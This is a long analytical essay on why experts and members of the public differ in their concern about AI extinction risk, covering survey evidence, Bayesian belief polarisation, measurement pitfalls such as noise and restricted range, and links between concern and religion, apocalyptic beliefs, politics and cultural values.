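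If the trough applies to AI, the people who train models should be less sure how the models will behave than the managers who buy them. This doubt need not make them calmer about extinction. Doubt about a system's reliability may make it seem less powerful, but it may also make it seem harder to control. Uncertainty can raise a probability estimate too. An engineer who is certain that the sceptics are right might put the risk at 0.1%, while one who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should put it at about 5%.

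### The deficit model

The *deficit model* is the idea that people fear a technology because they know too little about it, and that education will reassure them. Sociologists of science mostly use the name as a criticism.

One of their objections is that the experts may be the ones who lack relevant knowledge. In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but on some farms they lasted decades. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who later worked with Christley, found that scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the soil in the hills was largely peat. They had also paid little attention to what farmers knew about their own land and sheep, so the farmers' distrust was reasonable.

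People may also object to AI over issues that technical facts do not settle. A nurse who opposes an AI system for prioritising patients may understand its error rate and still want to know who will be responsible for its mistakes. Greater scientific certainty also does not reliably change how people respond. Pearce and Hollin (2015), in *Improving climate change communications*, note that scientists became more certain over 25 years that humans were changing the climate, yet many people felt that this had not prompted a significant response.

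The familiarity argument reverses the usual deficit model by blaming calm, rather than alarm, on ignorance. Field, for instance, concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by teaching its basic concepts. The sociologists' objections apply here too. A calm person may have heard the arguments and distrust the people making them, or doubt that anyone can predict the future that way. Still, ignorance sometimes does explain an opinion. Someone who is calm because they assume an AI could be switched off, and who has never heard a reply to that idea, is missing a relevant argument, whether or not it would persuade them.

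### What informed people disagree about

If one side knew more, we might expect the two sides to dispute facts that one of them had wrong. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested roughly this by analysing what guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The study used several language models to break each guest's opinions into premises, including unstated ones. It then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

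For those pairs, the researchers looked for *root* disagreements, those that do not depend on any other. They compared how often each kind of premise caused a root disagreement with how often it appeared in the arguments.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Many good AI systems could contain a bad one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
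| Forecast | AI will improve gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | No complex software has stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts produced about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Facts and values each caused relatively few, although facts were the most common kind of premise.

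The researchers' main example compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks people overstate its catastrophic risks, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and expects people's own AI assistants to block hostile ones, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine because it would require enormously complex software to stay error-free indefinitely. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether people could recover from a failure, and whether past success with countermeasures means much when there may be no second chance.

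The optimists sometimes argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it comes from human design rather than evolution. Instrumental convergence is a reply to that argument, so some optimists may not have known about it. But LeCun had argued publicly against instrumental convergence as early as 2019, and unfamiliarity cannot explain the views of people who know the idea and reject it.

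Language models made all the classifications. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were later sorted. The method seems able to detect disputes about values, since these appeared more often in arguments about AI companions, though there were too few of those arguments to be sure. Podcast guests are mostly experts or prominent people, and their stated reasons may differ from their real ones. The study is therefore weak evidence about why the public disagrees.

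Koçak and colleagues do not claim to explain why people hold the premises they do. Someone might forecast that AI will improve gradually because they know how models are trained, or because they generally expect the world to change slowly. So the results are evidence against a clash of moral values among these speakers, but not against a clash of epistemic worldviews.

### What each view predicts

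Suppose a pollster asks AI engineers, safety researchers and ordinary adults for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The pollster also tests how well they know the safety arguments and asks about their experience building or using AI systems at work.

| Respondent | If familiarity raises concern | If practical experience lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Has practical experience, does not know the arguments | Low estimate | Low estimate |
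| Knows the arguments, has no practical experience | High estimate | High estimate |
| Has both | High estimate | Low estimate |

The two views make the same prediction about the first two groups, so a poll showing that safety advocates worry more than engineers would not favor either. The useful comparison is among people who have both kinds of knowledge. The normal-technology argument also predicts that experienced people will worry more about harms such as job losses and surveillance, while the familiarity argument makes no specific prediction about those harms. If the certainty trough applies, people who build models should give wider ranges for their risk estimates than managers who buy the models.

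Even results from the group with both kinds of knowledge could be misleading, because engineers who found the arguments convincing may have moved into safety research, while those who did not may have stopped reading them. To learn whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, the pollster would need to know what people thought before hearing them, or to choose at random who hears them.

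## Other explanations, and how data could tell them apart

Some people may worry about AI, or not, for reasons that have little to do with their knowledge or general outlook. On a third view, concern mostly reflects circumstances: whether AI threatens a person's job, whether they use it or earn money from it, and whether they trust the authorities to control it. The questionnaire can also affect how much concern people report, even when two pollsters ask about the same thing.

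### Jobs, money and use of AI

In an earlier poll, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. Fear for jobs is a likely reason. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of American adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the figure was 63%. The gap fits self-interest, but self-interest doesn't easily explain why most of the older group also expected fewer jobs, since most people that age have retired.

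If self-interest were the main cause, people would also worry most about themselves, and they don't. In a survey of over 1,500 American workers reported in the Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 24% said AI threatened their own career and 42% said it threatened jobs in general. In a survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, reported in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

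Using AI seems to matter more than income or occupation. Workers in the Economic Innovation Group survey who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs. The researchers suggest that people learn AI's limits by using it. But people who dislike AI may avoid it, and well-paid office workers may use it more and feel more secure.

The researchers then divided the credit among three groups of traits. The result depends on the order in which traits enter the statistical model. If AI use enters first, it gets credit for all the explanatory power it shares with income, and if it enters last, it gets only what is left. The researchers therefore averaged over every possible order. Pessimistic beliefs accounted for about 47% of what the model explained about worry over jobs in general, AI use for about 37%, and characteristics such as earnings, age and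 party for about 16%. The model may explain only a small part of the differences between workers.

The "beliefs" included dissatisfaction with one's career and the view that good jobs are hard to find. Either a gloomy outlook or a bad job could lead a worker to both, so the 47% is not clear evidence for either worldview or circumstances. The survey also covered only work, and someone who fears for their job may never have thought about extinction.

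People who work for AI companies have a financial stake in them, which might lead them to play down the danger. But companies can also gain from claims that their products are immensely powerful, and people who expect a catastrophe may refuse to work there. Finding that AI employees are calm would therefore not show that their salaries are the reason. Following people as they change jobs or start using AI would be a better test. If concern depends on circumstances, it should change when those circumstances change, even if the person's religion and politics stay the same.

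### How the questionnaire shapes the answer

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes several response habits, including *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever one really thinks. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured fear of losing control to AI by asking people how far they agreed with statements expressing it. Someone who agrees with most statements would look worried on such a scale.

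Response habits could also make people's worries look more unified than they are. Travis M. asked about 16 concerns, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and found that people who worried about one tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. A general unease about AI may explain this pattern. But every item used the same scale, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned", so some people may have ticked high answers out of habit. Adding questions about dangers unrelated to AI would help to separate the two explanations.

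The most striking wording effect comes from a survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The Institute then asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1-in-X", after giving them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Neither number seems to reflect a settled belief, though we can't tell whether the format or the examples mattered more, because the Institute changed both.

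Researchers' answers seem steadier. Three versions of the extinction question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues all had medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The results of open questions, which people answer in their own words, depend on how the pollster counts the answers. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans included AI when they listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory counted "robots" and "computers" as AI but not "technology". Rethink Priorities' figure for Britons was about 9%, but the countries, recruitment methods and counting rules differed, so the gap doesn't show that Americans are more worried.

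These effects explain differences between polls better than differences between people. If a percentage scale pushes everyone's answer up, that doesn't explain why Ruth the pharmacist says 2% and her neighbour says 40% on the same form. The form could explain that gap only if it affected them differently, for example because one has thought about the question and the other is guessing. Circumstances, worldview and knowledge remain the main candidates for explaining differences between people.

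### Why a lasting disagreement proves little

It is tempting to test the knowledge explanation by showing both sides the same evidence and seeing whether they agree afterwards. But Nadia and Owen, who read about the same shutdown test, ended up further apart than they started. The reason is clearest in the *odds form* of Bayes' rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

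Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and another thinks there is a 25% chance. Both then get evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't. The first person's estimate rises to about 3%, as Nadia's did. The second person's odds go from 1:3 to 3:3, which is 50%. The gap has grown from 24 percentage points to 47, although both used the evidence fully. The table shows what happens if they receive more evidence of the same strength, each piece independent of the others.

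| Pieces of evidence | Person who started at 1% | Person who started at 25% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% | 24 |
| 1 | 3% | 50% | 47 |
| 2 | 8% | 75% | 67 |
| 3 | 21% | 90% | 69 |
| 5 | 71% | 99% | 28 |
| 10 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | under 1 |

They eventually agree, but only after a lot of evidence, and for a while each new piece makes their disagreement look larger. The second person's odds stay 33 times as high as the first person's throughout, so a lasting gap does not show that anyone ignored the evidence. Checking whether each person's odds moved, and by what factor, is more informative.

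*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated for four months without materially changing each other's views. The researchers thought this would be puzzling if the participants were good Bayesians, though the gap in views alone would not be. One side may have ignored the other's arguments, both may have heard them before, or the arguments on each side may have cancelled out.

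Even people whose beliefs move in opposite directions after they see the same evidence may be reasoning well. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

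The same could happen if an AI company announced that its new model was too dangerous to release. Someone who thinks companies are candid might become more worried. Someone who thinks companies hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones might become less worried. Trust in the company could affect how people interpret the evidence, just as knowing who has the white pieces could in a chess game.

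This defence has a limit, which Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*. On the standard Bayesian account, your current opinion should match your best estimate of your future rational opinion. So if a sceptic can predict that a month of reading about AI will make them more sceptical, they should be more sceptical already. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard assumptions.

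### Four tests

A single survey can show which traits go together and is quite good at ruling out large effects. Travis M. used twelve traits, including income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI, to predict people's average concern, and together they explained only 8% of the variation. So in that sample, most of the difference in general concern came from something else, or from traits the survey measured badly. But one survey can't show what causes what, so the link Field found between familiarity and concern has several possible explanations.

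**Random exposure to arguments.** If researchers randomly choose who reads an argument, the readers and non-readers should be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the argument. Travis M. randomly gave people either a one-sentence definition of each concern or the same definition with a longer description and examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer version, on a scale from 0 to 4. This difference was not statistically significant, but the results don't rule out an effect, since they are also compatible with a rise of about 0.28. Most participants said they already knew a moderate amount about AI, so some of the descriptions may have told them little.

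Without a comparison group, it is much harder to tell what effect an argument had. Kestin and Soares asked 89 people for their probability estimates before and after the Harvard talk, and the average rose by 6 percentage points. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to move more, as we would expect if they were learning something. But the attendees had chosen to come, and some may have given a higher number because they thought the organisers wanted one. Even well-run randomised experiments usually measure opinions within minutes, so they can't show whether the change lasts. They also test one text rather than the arguments in general.

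A panel survey questions the same people each time, so it can show who changed their mind after new events. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and has been between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out just before the rise, but these totals don't show who changed their mind. The 14-point rise could mean that 14% of Americans joined this group, or that 30% joined and 16% left. With a panel, researchers could tell these apart and see whether the people who changed were the ones who had learned something, changed jobs or belonged to a particular party.

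The weakness of panels is that an event like the launch of ChatGPT happens to everyone at once, alongside other news. The rise in liberals' concern in YouGov's polls between 2023 and 2026 coincided with rapid progress in AI and a change of party in the White House. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dutch researchers partly got around this problem by questioning a sample repeatedly after ChatGPT's launch and linking each person's news reading to what the articles contained. They found that exposure to the news did not influence people's perceptions of ChatGPT. This method compares people who read different amounts, but they still chose their own newspapers.

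**Whether accurate forecasters share a view.** If accurate forecasters tend to agree about AI risk, that is some reason to think their view comes from good judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions whose answers had become known. Their accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

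The questions were imperfect tests of skill, which weakens this evidence that skill is irrelevant. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about slow trends or rare events. Someone who predicts those well may still be bad at judging an unprecedented technology. The tournament also had few poor forecasters. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are) below the median participant, and having so few people in that part of the range makes any correlation harder to find.

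### Why "which predicts better" is easy to get wrong

A survey could find that religion predicts concern about AI better than knowledge does simply because it measured religion better. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. Noise in measuring a trait multiplies its correlation with concern by the square root of the reliability. Suppose knowledge and religious attendance both have a true correlation of 0.40 with concern, but the attendance question has a reliability of 0.9 and the knowledge question 0.4. The survey will find correlations of about 0.38 for attendance and 0.25 for knowledge. Squaring them makes attendance seem to explain more than twice as much of the variation in concern, though the two traits explain the same amount.

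Self-rated knowledge may be especially noisy. Of the 403 Americans who took Travis M.'s survey, four described themselves as world-class experts on AI.

Noise in measuring a trait also makes it harder to control for that trait. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a summer in which hot days increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which disappeared when they controlled for the recorded temperature. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. An analyst might have wrongly concluded from this that ice cream contributed to the deaths independently of the heat.

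Larger samples make this error more common, because they give the analyst enough data to detect the false effect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated one case with 30,000 people and fairly weak correlations, in which a trait with no effect of its own looked significant 76% of the time, compared with the usual standard of 5%. In a very large poll, religion could therefore appear to have a highly significant effect on concern "even after controlling for knowledge" when it has no separate effect.

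Temperature is a *confounder* here, something that affects both of the things a researcher is comparing. Income could be one for AI, if richer people both use AI more and worry less about losing work. But controlling for every available variable doesn't solve the problem. If religion affects concern partly by influencing what people read about AI, then comparing only people who have read the same things removes that part of religion's effect.

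The last problem is *restricted range*. If medical schools admit only the students with the best entrance exam results, those results may poorly predict which students become good doctors, even if they would predict it well across all applicants. Similarly, expertise may poorly predict concern about AI risk in a survey that covers only AI researchers, even if it would predict it well in a wider population.

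Suppose expertise and concern have a correlation of 0.40 in the whole population. Expertise then accounts for 16% of the variation in concern (0.40 squared), or 16 units out of 100. In a survey of a group whose expertise has half the population's spread, the part due to expertise falls from 16 units to 4, because variation depends on the square of the spread. The other 84 units are unchanged, so expertise accounts for 4 units out of 88, or about 4.5%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.21. The correlation is lower because people in the sample differ less in expertise, even though each extra unit of expertise still goes with the same change in concern.

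Researchers can sometimes reverse the calculation. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard formula from the psychologist Thorndike. If *r* is the correlation in the restricted sample and *k* is the population's spread divided by the sample's, the corrected correlation is *kr* / √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1)). With *r* = 0.213 and *k* = 2, this gives 0.40 again. The formula assumes a straight-line relation, which would be wrong if MacKenzie's certainty trough applied to AI. We would also need to know how much expertise varies in the whole population, which a self-rating question can't measure.

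Restricted range affects different traits in different surveys. Everyone in Field's survey had substantial experience of machine learning, but they varied a great deal in how well they knew the safety arguments, so it was a fair test of familiarity but a poor test of technical expertise. Surveys of the public include people of every religion and party but hardly any AI engineers. Comparing a correlation for politics from a public survey with a correlation for expertise from Field's would therefore be very misleading.

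### A survey that could answer the question

A good survey would combine the four tests and avoid these measurement problems. It would need at least the following parts:

| Part of the survey | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A random sample of the public, plus large extra groups of AI engineers and safety researchers | Gives expertise and familiarity their full range |
| A factual test of AI knowledge and a separate test of the safety arguments, with several questions on each value and circumstance | Reduces noise and makes the measures comparable |
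| Separate questions on concern, priority and the probability of a stated harm, with wording assigned at random | Shows how much depends on the question |
| Arguments from both sides for a random half, and unrelated reading for the rest | Shows whether the arguments change minds |
| The same questions again after six months and after major AI news | Shows whether changes last and who changes |
| Short-term forecasts that researchers can score | Shows whether accurate people share a view |

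The survey would also need questions about epistemic worldview, such as how fast people expect technology to change society and how much they trust long theoretical arguments.

If concern depends on knowledge, people who read unfamiliar arguments should change their odds more than people who already knew them, whatever their religion or politics. If it depends on value worldview, groups with different values should respond differently to the same text. If it depends on epistemic worldview, people who trust long arguments should change their odds a lot after reading, and people who distrust them hardly at all. If circumstances matter most, the reading should have little effect, and the largest changes should occur among people who lose work to AI or start using it. The answer is probably a mixture, and this design could estimate how much each explanation contributes.

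No published survey appears to do all of this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured perceived risk, knowledge, ideology, income, occupation and trust in government and technology firms together, with 14,239 observations. But the researchers used perceived risk as one of the causes of people's preferences about regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer in another way, since it measured religiosity, politics and use of AI among both AI researchers and the public, but its subject was AI that might have experiences of its own. In the public sample, people who used AI more were less likely to think such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI.

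The closest thing to the ideal is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2026 forecasts of major harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth round repeated a question, first asked in summer 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040. In the ninth round, the Institute asked how likely various harms would be if AI progress were slow or rapid. The answers help to separate people who expect slow progress from people who expect rapid progress and think it would be safe.

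LEAP's published results mostly compare groups chosen for their expertise or forecasting skill, rather than people with different religions, politics or jobs. The Institute could add questions about these differences and show arguments to a random half of the members. That would be much cheaper than starting a new panel, but the members who read the arguments would no longer be typical of the people they were chosen to represent.

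## Religion, politics and cultural values among the public

Most of the evidence on how religion, politics and values relate to concern about AI comes from one-time surveys of the public, so it shows which traits are associated with concern but not which cause it. The questions are usually about general worry or harms such as scams and job losses, and rarely about catastrophe.

### Religion

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys on religion and attitudes to AI. The first compared how religious people were with how anxious they felt about AI, in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how far they saw AI as a threat. In both, more religious people tended to have more negative attitudes. Both surveys measured general worry, which people could feel about their jobs or their children without thinking about extinction.

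The second survey also tested whether religion affects attitudes to AI through moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, or an aversion to "playing God". In the last case, religion would make people uncomfortable with humans taking over God's role, and that discomfort would make AI seem threatening. The researchers concluded that social identity and moral attitudes to interfering with nature may help explain the link. This fits the 2016 poll that Torres described, in which the most religious Americans were the most wary of gene editing and brain implants.

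Researchers usually test for a mediator by comparing people who have the same level of it and checking whether the original link shrinks. But the link would also shrink if the causes ran in a different order. For example, someone who already dislikes AI might be quicker to agree with a questionnaire item about scientists not playing God. The American survey also included only religious people, so it compares the devout with the less devout and is weak evidence about how believers differ from atheists.

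The October 2025 Clearer Thinking survey asked about religiosity and spirituality separately. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that spirituality predicted slightly higher average concern across the survey's 16 issues, with a coefficient of 0.12, while religiosity did not predict average concern. This contradicts the Chilean result less than it seems to. Religious people are often spiritual too, and a regression that includes both traits estimates how each relates to concern when the other is held constant. Religiosity might have predicted higher concern if the regression had left out spirituality.

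Spirituality was most clearly linked to concern about fully autonomous weapons, with a correlation of 0.25, which accounted for about 6% of the variation. No trait had a significant correlation above 0.15 with concern that people will hand increasing control to AI, an issue much closer to existential risk.

Religion can also make people more open to AI. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes eight experiments by Keisha Cutright of Duke and Mustafa Karataş of Nazarbayev University. Thinking actively about God made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations for things like films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners. Cutright began from the idea that people often see both religion and technology as diminishing the role of humans. Experiments are better evidence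 of causes than surveys are, but accepting a film recommendation is very different from judging whether AI is dangerous.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) suggests that wariness of AI and openness to it may coexist among religious people, and points to the popularity of religious chatbots. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and intense feelings. Averages could hide this difference, because a group that is half terrified and half thrilled may have the same average as one that hardly cares.

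The effect of religion may also differ between the public and AI researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* modelled views on AI that might have experiences of its own, controlling for age, gender, politics and use of generative AI. More religious members of the public were more likely to support regulating or banning such systems now, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them. We can't tell why from these data, though religious people who choose to build AI presumably have no religious objection to doing so.

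### Beliefs about the end of the world

People's beliefs about the end of the world may predict their reaction to AI risk better than how religious they are. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or of no religion. About a third believed that the world would end within their lifetime.

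The researchers measured five facets of apocalyptic belief. They then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk, which *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) lists as economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a tenth of national income.

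| Facet | What it measures | What people with high scores tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | See global risks as more severe and support extreme action |
| Human causation | Whether humans will bring it about | See global risks as more severe and support extreme action |
| Divine causation | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Support extreme action less |
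| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | Tolerate more risk and support extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad | Tolerate more risk and support extreme action, if they thought it would be good |

Two members of the same church who both think the end of the world is near could still disagree about trying to prevent it. A member who expects people to cause it with their own weapons has an obvious reason to support drastic prevention, while one who expects God to cause it on a day already fixed may think prevention is pointless or even disobedient.

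The last row puzzled the researchers, since people who look forward to the end of the world might be expected to do nothing. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter and a utopia will follow. This helps explain why they tolerate such threats, but not why they support martial law.

Most participants, religious or not, thought humans would play a part in the fate of the species, but religious groups differed more on other beliefs. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief in a divine cause and were more positive about the end of the world, while the non-religious scored low on both and thought the end was further away. Religion could therefore both raise and lower the same person's support for action, since believing the end is near goes with more support and believing in a divine cause goes with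 less. A pollster who asked only about church attendance might see almost no effect of religion.

These findings combine five kinds of risk, and only one of them, technological risk, included AI, along with disinformation. Random assignment would have given about 280 people the technological risk to read about, too few to distinguish a correlation smaller than about 0.12 from zero. The study is good evidence about how Americans respond to global dangers in general, but showing that the same pattern holds for AI would take a larger sample. Participants also rated the severity of the risk they read about rather than estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

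End-of-world beliefs were fairly strong predictors of people's views on risk by the standards of this field. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. Political affiliation and income were weaker predictors. Petrova adds that the results held when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

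The 15% figure probably somewhat overstates the importance of these beliefs. Agreeing that humans will soon bring about the end of the world is close to saying that global risks are severe, so the two questions partly measure the same opinion. We should expect them to correlate even if neither belief causes the other. The facet about God is more informative because it doesn't restate the outcome.

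### Party and ideology

In YouGov's polls, the gap between American liberals and conservatives in concern about AI ending humanity grew from 3 points in 2023 to 17 points in 2026, when liberals were more concerned. Studies of general worry about AI have found smaller political differences, and not always in the same direction.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) analyses an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,255 American adults. It uses *latent class analysis*, a method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers without the researcher defining the groups in advance. The study grouped people by their answers to nine questions, none of them about catastrophe. Six were about concern over biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs, and the other three were about excitement,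 trust and regulation.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about all six harms; 79% distrust AI with important decisions |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six; 68% distrust AI |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six; 46% distrust AI |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No typical level of concern; 44% more excited than concerned |

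The researchers then checked which traits predicted a person's group, using the Concerned Pragmatists as the baseline. They reported *odds ratios*, which are how many times higher the odds are for one kind of person than for another. For Republicans compared with Democrats, the odds ratio for Extreme Alarm was 1.20. Suppose that, of the Democrats in either Extreme Alarm or the Concerned Pragmatists, 40% are in Extreme Alarm, which gives odds of 40:60. Multiplying by 1.20 gives 48:60, so about 44% of otherwise similar Republicans in those two groups would be in Extreme Alarm.

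Ideology worked in the opposite direction. Each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative multiplied the odds of Extreme Alarm by 0.90. The two effects almost cancel out for typical partisans. A conservative Republican is two steps from a liberal Democrat, so the combined ratio is 0.90 × 0.90 for ideology × 1.20 for party, or about 0.97. The difference is noticeable only at the extremes, where a very conservative Republican's odds are about a fifth lower than a very liberal Democrat's.

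The largest political result was that independents' odds of being Moderate Skeptics were about twice those of Democrats (odds ratio 2.09, with a fairly wide margin of error from 1.48 to 2.95). Rafe and colleagues suggest that political disengagement goes with a moderate view of AI. Disengaged people may also be more likely to choose the middle answer on a survey.

A year later, Travis M. found no significant link between politics and average concern in a regression with separate measures of overall, fiscal and social conservatism. Because these measures are similar, including all three makes it hard to detect the effect of any one. But conservatism also had almost no link with concern when Travis M. tested each of the 16 issues separately, except for inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and bias and discrimination (−0.16). Conservatives were less concerned about both. These issues divided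 Americans long before AI did, so people may have applied their existing views to a new case.

In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg, asked at least 2,000 people in each of seven countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, whether AI requires regulation. It also showed people pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulation, and ideology didn't affect which proposals people preferred. People who thought AI was risky wanted more regulation and leaned more towards safety.

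This is weaker evidence that ideology is irrelevant to *concern*. The model includes both ideology and perceived risk. If being on the left makes people see AI as riskier, and that makes them want regulation, the whole effect will appear in the model as an effect of perceived risk. People can also want rules for AI, as they do for food, without being especially frightened of AI.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, however, right-wing members of the public were less likely to support regulating AI with experiences of its own, and more likely to want governments to do nothing. One possible explanation for the difference is that Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation at all, which hardly anyone on the left or right disputes, while the other researchers asked about passing regulation now.

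It is unclear why YouGov's 2026 gap is so much bigger than those in the other surveys. The focus on extinction can't fully explain it, since YouGov also asked about extinction in 2023 and found almost no gap. Politics may have changed after the Pew and Clearer Thinking surveys. Or liberals may have become more concerned about extinction while remaining about as worried as conservatives about scams and lost jobs. A poll that asked the same people about all of these risks every year would settle the question.

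### Cultural values

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) tested cultural theory more directly, with a survey of 3,524 American adults in the spring of 2021, before ChatGPT. The survey measured two values from Kahan's work, individualism and egalitarianism, along with general aversion to risk and "techno-skepticism", an unease about new technology and the motives of the people who develop it. Participants said how far they expected AI to benefit themselves and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. The survey didn't ask about worry.

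To see how much the values added to the explanation of people's opinions about AI, the researchers fitted a statistical model with and without a direct path from values to those opinions. The model included age, gender, race, education, income, job type, politics and whether people lived in a city.

| Opinion about AI | Variation explained without values | Variation explained with values |
|---|---|---|
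| It will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| It will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| People should manage it carefully | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| The government should regulate it | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| People should use it | 46.1% | 47.0% |

Adding values to the model at least doubled the variation it explained in the first four opinions. Values added little for the last, support for AI, because the model already included expected benefits, and people who expect AI to help them nearly always want to use it.

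These findings only partly support cultural theory. Individualists were more supportive of AI, as the theory predicts, but so were egalitarians, even though the theory predicts that they would distrust it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. That was in 2021, and they might feel differently now. People with a general dislike of risk were also more supportive of AI, which is hard to explain on any theory.

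The techno-skepticism scale has a circularity problem similar to the one Boholm saw in cultural theory. Its four statements include "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". Someone who agrees with these is already expressing a view that covers AI. Techno-skepticism might still be a real outlook that people had before they heard of AI, but it is close enough to the outcome that we should expect a correlation. The combined figures don't show how much of the improvement came from techno-skepticism rather than from individualism and egalitarianism.

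The 2021 survey also suggests that ideology can look unimportant when answers to different questions about AI are averaged, because the differences can cancel out. Conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of using it for predictive policing and autonomous weapons. They also expected fewer benefits from AI but were less keen on government regulation.

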